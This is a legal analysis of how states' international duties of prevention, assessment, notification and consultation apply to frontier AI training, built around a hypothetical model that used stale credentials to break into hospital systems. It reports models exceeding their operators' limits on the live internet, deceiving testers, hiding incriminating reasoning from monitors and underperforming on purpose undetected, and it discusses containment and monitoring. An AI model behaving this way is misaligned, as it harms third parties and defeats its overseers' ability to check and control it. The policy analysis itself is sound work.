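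The judges required more diligence for riskier work. They considered prospecting for minerals less risky than detailed exploration, and exploration less risky than extraction. They added that different minerals might call for different standards. A government could similarly require little of a company training a small AI model, more of one training a frontier model, and still more before it gives that model access to the internet.

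The diligence required of a state also changes over time. The older seabed regulations, on metallic nodules, required contractors to use the best technology available, while the newer ones, on sulphide deposits, required the "best environmental practices". The judges saw this change as a sign of advancing knowledge and thought the higher standard should now apply under the older regulations too, unless there was a specific reason against it. A government that copied the best AI safety rules of 2024 and never reviewed them could likewise fall below the standard as knowledge advanced.

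The judges were stricter on poorer countries than the International Law Commission was. They held that the general responsibilities of sponsors apply equally to developing and developed states, because otherwise companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the controls were lightest. Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standards for every sponsor, whatever its finances. That is right about the general duty, but the judges also said that precaution may demand more of developed states, depending on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. Applied to AI, this approach would stop a country from attracting data centres by promising not to scrutinise them, and would require the most from the few countries that employ experts in testing frontier models.

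The judges made precaution part of due diligence, so a sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. They pointed to a 1999 order in which the tribunal found that measures were urgent even though it could not settle a scientific dispute between Japan, Australia and New Zealand over southern bluefin tuna stocks.

Seabed mining has a treaty and detailed regulations, and the judges saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law. However, the Commission reached a similar result for states of origin in its commentary on Article 3 of the 2001 articles. It said that appropriate measures may include steps taken out of "abundant caution" before there is full scientific certainty, if the possible damage is serious or irreversible. A state's capacity again affects how much it must do.

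An uncertain danger does not always release a state from its treaty obligations. Hungary abandoned work on Danube dams that it owed under a 1977 treaty, and argued that dangers to the environment entitled it to end the treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected that argument, partly because Hungary could have dealt with the vague "peril" by other means. But the danger was enough for the court to tell Hungary and Slovakia to re-examine the power plant's effects on the environment. The comparison with AI needs some care, because Hungary was trying to escape an obligation, and the law makes that harder than taking precautions.

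### Three kinds of ignorance

Under the Commission's commentary, a state of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it must take continuing measures to identify which activities are dangerous. These two rules are compatible if "unforeseeable" means what a government would have missed even after a proper search. On that reading, a danger is not unforeseeable merely because the government chose not to look for it.

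A government accused of failing to prevent harm from a misaligned model could claim not to have known that such systems can misbehave at all, that this particular model would misbehave, or how it would do so.

A state has a good defence if it genuinely and reasonably did not know that a technology could do any harm. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs as safe gases for refrigerators, and no government could have known then that they would damage the ozone layer. That defence became much weaker in 1974, when two chemists worked out how the gases could destroy ozone. From then on, governments had what the seabed opinion calls "plausible indications" of the risk, although scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985.

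Ignorance that this particular model would misbehave should not be a defence. Aviation regulators have to require maintenance even though they do not know which aircraft will crash. Under the commentary, the state need only have known, or been in a position where it should have known, that the "given activity" carried a risk of significant harm, even if it could not predict the outcome. If the developer had tested the model and found nothing wrong, the government's best argument would be that it knew about the risk from AI in general but not from this training run. That argument would succeed if the test was reliable enough to catch the problem. A clean result from an unreliable test reduces the care that the government owes but does not remove the duty, because the risk remains.

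Ignorance of how the model would cause harm is also a poor defence. The Commission requires the *degree* of harm to be foreseeable and does not mention how the harm comes about. Domestic courts have long drawn this distinction. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The paraffin vapour exploded, which nobody could have expected, and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. Similarly, the government in the overnight accident did not have to foresee the slow machines or the old file with the login details. It would be enough that it could foresee a model breaking into somebody's computers to finish a job.

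This limits what evidence an affected state can use. Proof that AI systems give biased answers would not make a break-in foreseeable, because bias is a different kind of harm. Similarly, evidence of small break-ins does not establish that a government should have foreseen millions of deaths. A government therefore benefits most from uncertainty about how much damage a misaligned model could do before anyone stopped it.

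### What a government could know by September 2026

Early in 2026, a government could still say that the most alarming behaviour had appeared only in artificial tests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using one of its models to review tens of millions of runs by the coding agents its staff used. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the system had found no scheming, sabotage or deliberate underperformance in real use. The most common problems were getting round restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each in under 1 per cent of traffic. The first of these was already relevant to the overnight accident, in which the model got round a restriction.

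The evidence grew much stronger in July, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The British government's AI Security Institute was running two exercises in which an agent attacks a simulated network to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, and some of these actions were aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack through software that others relied on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. The other model involved was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body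 confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

These numbers do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary work, because one attempt may have produced several of the 19 instances and the testers had asked for attacks. OpenAI attributes two of the actions to its own model and says the institute had switched off that model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and the institute considers this omission a possible cause. Even so, an agent went beyond where its operators intended it to work because that looked like a way to finish the task, much as the company's model did in the overnight accident. Britain would also find it especially hard to plead ignorance, since one of its own agencies ran the test.

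Developers have published many findings that go against their own interest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal programming work, Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, but it also found Astra harder to monitor. Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

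*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results from different tests. In a trap that imitated the conditions of the July break-in, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work settings the improvement was only two- or threefold, and in the simulation the milder flags were almost as common as before. The post infers that OpenAI had trained away particular misbehaviour without correcting the underlying problem, and considers the pattern difficult to explain otherwise. This is too confident, since a model might improve most on the worst behaviour because its developers worked hardest on that, and still be safer overall. But a government should not treat a score of zero in one trap as a measure of what the model will do elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6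 Astra System Card* (2026), which now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse than the one before it. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. A government therefore cannot assume that each model will be at least as well behaved as the one before it, even when the same company makes both within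 weeks of each other.

A model can behave better and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company considered the model its best-aligned release and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. Since the Commission ties the care a state owes to the degree of hazard, a government may owe more care for a more capable model even if it misbehaves less often.

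Together, this evidence is enough to rule out the defence that nobody knew such systems could misbehave. Most of it comes from the developers, which have commercial reasons to present their models as safe, so their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. The evidence was also public, so a government with a frontier developer on its territory should have read it.

### Experts who doubt a catastrophe

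The evidence about scale is much more disputed. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which some 30 countries support. Its first edition, in January 2025, noted that experts' views on whether humans could lose control of AI ranged from implausible to likely. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

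Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long dismissed the fear that it will wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take years to adapt and are reluctant to hand important decisions to unreliable machines. On this view, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, and a misaligned model would lack the power to do irreversible harm.

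Such doubts would matter in court, but less than a government might hope. The seabed judges asked for plausible indications of risk, which can exist even when experts disagree. The doubters also mostly dispute how much damage models could do, not whether they sometimes deceive people or exceed their instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend familiar precautions such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. A government that shared their outlook would still have had reason to require the company to prevent its model from accessing old passwords.

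The doubts do affect how drastic the measures must be. Monitoring and isolation are easy to justify because they cost little and are widely agreed on. A government that stopped a valuable training run would be relying much more heavily on the disputed forecasts.

### Care without a reliable test

No test can yet confirm that a frontier model is safe. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote in the system card for Astra that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it did not like. This is only one researcher's suspicion, but the published test results would look much the same if it were correct.

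The duty requires a state to make its best efforts, not to prove that a model is safe. A government that cannot check whether a model is well aligned can still limit the damage a misaligned one could do. The developer can run the model on isolated computers, remove stray login details, record everything the model does, and widen its access step by step. Inspectors can verify all of this without understanding how the model works internally. For example, they can check whether a computer is connected to the internet, just as inspectors at a chemical plant check whether a valve is shut.

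OpenAI says it took such precautions for Astra and similar models, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of complete runs, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. When a leading developer adopts these precautions, other governments can hardly say that they are impossible or too expensive for domestic developers. The standard of care can thus rise without a new treaty, as it did for seabed mining.

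The weakness of this approach is that the industry may end up writing its own standard. The Commission wants national laws to incorporate accepted international standards, which serve as a reference point for judging whether a government's measures are suitable. For misalignment, there is no accepted international standard for how reliable a model or its containment must be, so a government could copy the developers' checklist into a regulation and call that diligence. The *Alabama* arbitrators would answer that ordinary practice does not settle what diligence requires. But a court would still need evidence that better measures were available, and much of that evidence would be held by the companies.

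A government also has to revise its precautions over time. Monitoring worked better when models wrote out their reasoning plainly, and Astra's results suggest it may become less dependable. A rule that relied entirely on reading a model's reasoning might have been good care in 2025 but inadequate two years later.

By these standards, the government in the overnight accident would probably have met its duty if it had required isolation and checks for stray passwords and inspected the company from time to time, even if bad luck with one old file still led to the accident. If it had left everything to the company's judgement after the events of July 2026, it would have had a weak defence.

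### When care could mean refusing permission

Article 3 cannot mean that governments must refuse every risky training run, although it might if read literally. It lets them settle for minimising the risk only when they cannot prevent the harm, and refusing a run is the only measure certain to prevent harm from it. But the articles exist to manage lawful activities, and the Commission wrote that preventive measures should not cost so much that the activity becomes economically unviable.

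The remark about cost comes from Article 10, which lists what states should weigh when they negotiate over a dangerous activity. They should compare the activity's social, economic and technical advantages with the potential harm to the affected state, and consider whether the harm could be repaired and whether the operator could achieve the same result more safely. The Commission took the idea of balancing partly from a 1927 German case about water sinking out of the Danube, in which the court weighed one state's gain against the other's injury.

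The International Law Commission records that some governments raised the worry in the General Assembly's legal committee that this bargaining would weaken the duty of care. The special rapporteur replied that balancing only defined the obligation in a mutually acceptable way and took nothing away from it. That slightly overstates the case, because a duty that takes account of cost must sometimes require less than one that does not. But the reply does mean that a government could not use the value of its AI industry as a reason to do nothing.

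The same factors can support refusal. Nobody could repair a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the prospect of compensation would carry no weight. A developer might get most of the benefit from a narrower model, or from the same model a year later with better containment. The articles also require a state to act if an operator breaks the terms of its permission and, where appropriate, to withdraw the permission and forbid the activity altogether.

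A good government has the staff and resources to monitor what it permits. The clearest case for refusing to permit frontier training is therefore when a government has nobody able to supervise it and cannot borrow the expertise from elsewhere. Permitting it then would be careless, and the government can conclude this without settling the scientific dispute about catastrophe.

A capable government would less often have a duty to refuse permission. The strongest example would be a developer that found its model deceiving testers and evading monitoring, wanted to continue anyway, and could not show how it would contain the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was not quite that case, and OpenAI withheld it voluntarily. That decision concerned release, but a model can also cause harm abroad during training or internal use, as the overnight accident illustrates. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to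 be safe inside the company as well. Under the duty of prevention, the government would have to check that for itself.

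## Permission, assessment, notice and consultation before the activity starts

Articles 5 to 14 and Article 16 of the 2001 articles partly define "all appropriate measures" by setting out steps for a state of origin to take, most of them before a dangerous activity begins. The steps were written with factories and dams in mind, and some suit frontier training much better than others.

Suppose the company in the overnight accident later plans a larger model. It wants to start training on 1 March and finish at the end of June, and its engineers will use early versions for their own programming from May. On 1 January it tells its government about the plan. Assume for now that the duty covers harm done by software.

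### Monitoring and permission

Article 5 requires states to take legislative, administrative or other action to carry out the articles, including setting up "suitable monitoring mechanisms". The International Law Commission uses this phrase mainly to mean inspection, which a government can organise before it approves anything. To monitor training, a government first has to know who is planning large runs. It could require developers to report any run above a certain amount of computing power, and data centres to report customers who buy that much. But as training methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same result, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

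Article 6 requires the state's permission before the activity begins. Each government can choose the form of permission, so it could license every run separately or license the developer and attach conditions. A government that merely raised no objection would not comply.

Any major change that may increase the risk or alter its nature also needs permission. The Commission's examples include extra production capacity, large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and moving an airport runway. A change that turns a harmless activity into a dangerous one needs permission too. Giving a model internet access for the first time would plausibly require permission, as would letting hundreds of copies work together unsupervised.

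Developers change their models all the time. The company might adjust its training tasks every week from March to June, and nobody could say in advance which adjustment would teach the model to look for passwords. If every adjustment needed permission, officials would be running the project, which Article 5 does not require. A workable licence would list the changes that need a fresh decision and the test results that require the company to stop and seek permission, much as the Trail smelter had to cut back in response to gas readings.

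Training already under way when a state adopts these rules also needs permission. The Commission accepts that operators may need time to comply and lets the state decide whether work should stop in the meantime. If the state then refuses permission, the Commission expects it to stop the activity.

### Assessing a model that does not exist yet

Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could cause abroad. Operators normally carry out these assessments under government guidelines, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate them and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If a government institute carelessly endorsed the company's safety report, the government could not blame the company for the mistake.

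The assessment has to cover possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states, but the articles otherwise leave its content to national law. The Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders, has a more detailed list that would adapt well to AI. The list includes reasonable alternatives to the project, including doing nothing, as well as the methods and assumptions behind the predictions and any gaps in knowledge. The company would then have to compare its plan with a smaller or more isolated run, and report what its testers could not measure.

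More basically, there is nothing to test before 1 March. Designers know roughly what a chemical plant will emit before it is built, but the company could only extrapolate from earlier models, and GPT-6.1 Astra showed how unreliable that can be. A government should therefore treat the first assessment as provisional and require further assessments during training, before the engineers start using the model in May, and before release.

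Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) make a similar argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. They point out that dangers can arise during training, as a model develops abilities that could let it deceive people or get round safety measures. They want developers to document their safety work throughout development and let independent auditors check it, as makers of aviation software already do. They also warn that paperwork can hide danger. Japan's nuclear industry had formal procedures for managing risk before the Fukushima disaster but, according to research they cite, tended to overlook uncomfortable knowledge.

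### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

Judges have enforced assessment more clearly than the other steps, beginning with a dispute over two pulp mills. In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay issued initial environmental permits for mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina. A Finnish company built one of them, which began operating in November 2007. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes it as among the largest in the world. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans, notify the other country if significant damage was possible, and negotiate. Argentina took Uruguay to court in May 2006.

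According to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, Uruguay issued the permits without informing the river commission, which had asked for the information several times. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after issuing the initial permits, and it authorised construction while the two countries were still negotiating. The judges found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by doing so. They found by 11 votes to 3 that it had not breached its obligations to protect the river, because they had no conclusive evidence of harm or of a lack of due diligence.

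Most of those procedural obligations came from the 1975 treaty and do not bind other countries. But the International Court of Justice (2010) held that assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" if a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that skipped it would not have exercised due diligence. The assessment must come before the project, and monitoring must continue, where necessary, throughout the project.

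The Court found no general rule on what an assessment must contain, so each state decides this based on the size and nature of the project and the harm it is likely to do. A government supervising an AI company would therefore have much freedom to choose tests. But the Court also expects a state to conduct the assessment with due diligence, so tests that ignored known cases of models breaking into computers would probably not be enough.

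The Court declared that Uruguay had broken the treaty and considered this declaration sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. It refused to order the mill dismantled or to award compensation for losses to tourism and farming, because Uruguay had breached only its procedural obligations and had been free to build once the negotiating period ended in February 2006.

### A road without an assessment

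In December 2010 Costa Rica began building a road beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. The road was to be nearly 160 kilometres long, with 108 kilometres following the river and about half of that stretch within 100 metres of the bank. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river and that nobody had assessed the danger beforehand.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) extended the duty to assess from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. This makes the duty easier to apply to AI, since nobody would have to show that training a model is an industrial activity, although the Court was discussing environmental harm.

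The judgment also put the steps in order:

1. Before starting, the state finds out whether the activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. If it does, the state carries out a full assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state notifies the potentially affected state and consults it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk, but it produced no evidence of one. The judges therefore considered the length of the road, its closeness to the river, the steep slopes, the chance of hurricanes and the protected wetlands nearby, and concluded that a full assessment had been necessary. Costa Rica had produced several studies since 2012, but these described the effects of stretches it had already built, so they came too late to influence the design.

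Costa Rica also argued that an emergency exempted it from assessing the road. Nicaraguan forces had occupied land near the mouth of the river, and Costa Rica said the road would help it reach and evacuate border communities. The Court pointed out that the road would take years to finish and served only part of the area, and that Costa Rica had declared the emergency after work began. It did not decide whether a real emergency could excuse a state from assessment. A government might similarly claim that it has no time to assess its AI models because a rival country is catching up, but a race that goes on for years would be unlikely to qualify as an emergency.

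In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the International Court of Justice held unanimously that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess. Nicaragua could not prove significant harm, however, because soil from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the sediment in the river. The remedy was again a declaration, and Costa Rica remained bound to assess any further works in the area that carried a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica had also complained about Nicaragua's dredging of the river, but the Court found in the same judgment that the dredging had carried no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or notify Costa Rica.

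Because Costa Rica had carried out no assessment, the Court declined to examine whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. A government that assesses nothing may therefore escape a finding that it should have notified its neighbours, although it will still be found in breach of the duty to assess. The company's government would be in much the same position as Costa Rica if it let training begin on 1 March without even a preliminary look at the risk. It would owe other states no notice if it had looked carefully and reasonably found no significant risk.

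### Notifying nearly every state

Under Article 8, if an assessment indicates a risk, the state of origin must notify the affected state in good time and send the technical information behind the assessment, including its own analysis and the raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to permit the activity.

The Commission assumed that most activities would involve only a few states. This is true of a pulp mill, which endangers the countries along its river, but a model that can break into servers endangers every country that has servers. The company's government would have to notify more than 190 others, some of which would study the test results mainly to help their own developers. As a partial solution, the Commission's commentary on Article 12 suggests that states can exchange information through a competent international organisation if many of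 them are affected. States have not yet given any organisation the job of receiving confidential assessments of frontier models. Until they do, a government could send every state a summary and give further details to those that ask.

The waiting period is an even bigger obstacle. If the government sent its notices on 1 January and one country took the full six months to reply, the government could not permit the training run until 1 July, the day after the company had planned to finish it. By then the company might want to train a different model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned the next version for October.

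A government could reduce the delay by notifying other states of a developer's programme for the whole year, with limits on each run. It would then wait only once, unless the developer wanted to make a major change. But foreign experts would be commenting on the plan before anyone knew what the models could do, so the government would also have to send them later test results.

The six-month period is probably not part of customary law. In the 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice described the duty to notify and consult without mentioning a fixed period. A government bound only by custom could probably set a shorter deadline, as long as other states had a real chance to study the information and answer.

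### Lake Lanoux and the absence of a veto

If any of the states concerned asks for consultations, Article 9 requires them all to consult in good faith and look for preventive measures that each can accept. The hospitals' country might ask the company to keep the model off the internet until it has passed certain tests. If the states cannot agree, the state of origin may permit the activity anyway, though it must still take the other state's interests into account.

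The Commission relied here on the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a dispute over a lake on the French side of the Pyrenees. Its water flowed down the River Carol into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 million to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same amount of water to the Carol before the river reached the border. Spain argued that France could not do this without Spain's agreement.

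The arbitrators decided that France could go ahead without Spain's consent. They found no consent requirement in the treaties between the two countries or in customary law, and reasoned that such a requirement would let a state paralyse its neighbour's power over its own territory. France did have to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to Spanish interests, and the arbitrators were satisfied that it had.

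Consultation can improve a project even when the consulted state has no veto. In 1953 France proposed to divert water and return only as much as Spanish users actually needed. After Spain objected and asked for talks, France adopted a plan to return all of it. The later *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* requires the French electricity company to return a quantity equal to the natural flow it diverts.

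A veto over AI would be far more drastic than one at Lake Lanoux would have been. If frontier training affects nearly every state, any one of them could stop it worldwide, perhaps to hold back a competitor rather than to protect its people. Some people who fear a catastrophe might welcome that, but they would need a treaty to achieve it.

They could point out that the danger at Lake Lanoux was small. The arbitrators noted that Spain had not clearly claimed that the works would create an abnormal risk, and that France had offered good technical guarantees. France could replace the water it took, while a developer has nothing comparable to offer a country that fears millions of deaths. This is a fair reason to doubt that the award settles the question for the most dangerous training runs. But the Commission wrote the 2001 articles with ultrahazardous activities in mind, and it rejected a veto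 for those too.

During consultations, the states weigh the factors in Article 10, which include the value of the activity, the possible harm, and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home. A country that lets its own companies train models without supervision could hardly insist that a neighbour isolate its data centres. This would weaken complaints between the United States and China more than complaints from countries with no frontier developers. The states also consider who is willing to pay for prevention. The operator or the state of origin bears the basic cost, but an affected state that wants extra protection can offer to contribute. For example, a group of worried governments could pay for additional testing.

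### When a state hears nothing

A government that received no notice can request it under Article 11 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity may cause it significant harm. The request must include a documented explanation of those grounds. The Commission wanted to rule out requests based on a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the state of origin still thinks it owes no notice, it must give documented reasons, and the other state can then demand prompt consultations.

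While those consultations last, the state of origin must, if the other state asks, introduce feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to letting a foreign government pause a training run. A pause would be fairly easy in practice, since developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one, though the expensive machines would stand idle or do other work in the meantime.

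The hospitals' country could meet the conditions after the overnight accident because it would have records of the intrusion. A country that had suffered no harm would depend on what developers publish, what employees reveal and perhaps satellite pictures of new data centres. These might show that a large run was under way, but not what was dangerous about it. The state of origin would also judge for itself whether a suspension was appropriate, at least until a court considered the matter. A government asking for a suspension would have to show that customary law requires one, and neither the pulp mills judgment nor the 2015 judgment gives much support for that.

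### Keeping others informed, and keeping secrets

Under Article 12, the states concerned must exchange useful safety information for as long as the activity goes on. For example, if the hospitals' security staff noticed a strange login in May, their government should tell the company's government, which might otherwise never learn of it. The exchange continues after an activity ends if something dangerous remains. The Commission's example is nuclear waste. Saved copies of a model are a reasonable equivalent, since someone could run or steal them years later.

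Article 13 requires states to inform the public, including people in other countries, and to find out what they think. Officials can do this for a pulp mill by holding a meeting in the nearest town, but for a frontier model the best they could do might be to publish an assessment and invite comments from anyone. The article has limited support in case law. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice found that none of the instruments Argentina relied on created a duty to consult local people, although Uruguay had consulted them.

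In all this sharing, Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets, intellectual property and information vital to its national security. The Commission meant this exception to be narrow, and the state must still cooperate in good faith and give as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. For frontier AI, though, the exception could cover most of what a foreign expert would want to see. Training methods are trade secrets, and national law normally determines what counts as one. Detailed evidence that a model can break into networks may also be a security secret, sometimes with good reason, because criminals could use it.

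One way around this is to let trusted people see the evidence and report only their conclusions. Kierans and colleagues propose independent auditors who can examine a developer's work while protecting its trade secrets. Governments could agree on auditors whom both sides trust. The affected state would then learn, for example, that the model had escaped from its test environment three times, but not how.

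Article 16 requires contingency plans, prepared where appropriate with the affected state and international organisations. The Commission mentions early warning systems, trained staff and national points of contact. For the planned run, this could mean a rehearsed way to cut the company's machines off from the internet, and a telephone number that the hospitals' national response team answers at night. Such a plan is useful even if the assessment was wrong, because it doesn't depend on predicting why the model will misbehave. But it has to work quickly, and it would be of little use once copies of the model were running on other people's machines.

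### What frontier AI laws require

By December 2026 several governments had adopted laws requiring some of these steps, mostly assessment and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, a stage many AI rules do not cover. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the loss of the hospitals' appointment records would fall well short of that.

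SB 53 handles secrecy much as Article 14 does. Companies can remove trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but must describe in general terms what they removed and justify it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. California may pass these reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require anyone to send them abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that large developers will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier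 developers, starting in 2028.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models start at a lower threshold. Kierans and colleagues explain that, under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer needs no permission, though the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

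These duties also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so European officials can learn about an American model from its developer without waiting for the US government to notify them. For a large market, this is probably more useful than Article 8. A small country could pass the same law, but a developer might stop selling there.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closer to requiring permission. A company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator before launching a public service that could influence public opinion. However, the measures exempt research and development that the company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover the planned run from March to June or the engineers' use of the model.

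### Three proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three main proposals, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

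| Law or proposal | Permission | Risk assessment | Reporting and checks | Must a government notify other states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | No | Yes, by large developers | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, only registration | Yes, under the developer's framework | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
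| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | No | Yes, under the developer's framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | No, but the developer notifies the Commission | Yes, by the developer | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | No duty to notify countries outside the EU |
| China, Interim Measures (in force) | In effect, before public launch | Yes, for certain public services | Filing with the regulator | No |
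| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Power to block dangerous models | Yes | New federal regulator | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, before release | Yes | New federal regulator | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies | None reported |

Article 6 requires permission before the risky activity starts, so approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late. By then, the company's engineers would have been using the new model since May. Evaluators inside the company could see what happened during those months, so the SAFE AI Act fits the articles better on this point, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

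None of the laws in force or adopted provides for consulting a foreign government before training begins. American states could do little about this, since the federal government conducts foreign relations and would answer any complaint from the hospitals' country. Any of the three federal proposals would at least give the federal government most of the information that a notice under Article 8 must contain.

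## Responsibility and compensation after harm

If the hospitals' country wanted redress for the overnight accident, it would rely on the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission set out that law in its articles on state responsibility, which it finished in the same year as its articles on prevention. The hospitals' country would have to show that the state of origin owed it a duty of prevention, that the state's government failed to exercise due diligence, and that this failure harmed the hospitals.

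### The government's own failure

Under the articles on state responsibility, conduct counts as the state's own if it comes from an official body or from people the state directs or controls, or if the state later adopts it. The conduct of the company and its model meets none of these conditions, but it doesn't need to, because the complaint is about what the government itself neglected, such as making rules or sending inspectors. Applying this to AI, Coco and Dias argue that a state may be liable for failing to prevent harm whoever caused it, even if no individual can be held accountable for the machine's error.

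Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that they had not at first acted for Iran, but it held Iran responsible from the start because the authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy. A court could deal with a misaligned model similarly, without deciding whether a machine can act or intend anything. It would look at the conduct of every level of government, so California's laws and omissions would count as those of the United States.

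### Proving that better supervision would have helped

Investigators could probably use server logs to show that the model overwrote the hospitals' records, but it is harder to show that a more careful government would have prevented this. Without that proof, a government can breach its duty to prevent harm and owe no compensation. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, whether or not an attempt would have succeeded. But the Court refused compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that an attempt would have prevented the massacre.

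In the overnight accident, much would depend on which precaution the government had neglected. Requiring developers to remove old login details would very likely have prevented the break-in, whereas another round of alignment tests might have made no difference because such tests miss so much.

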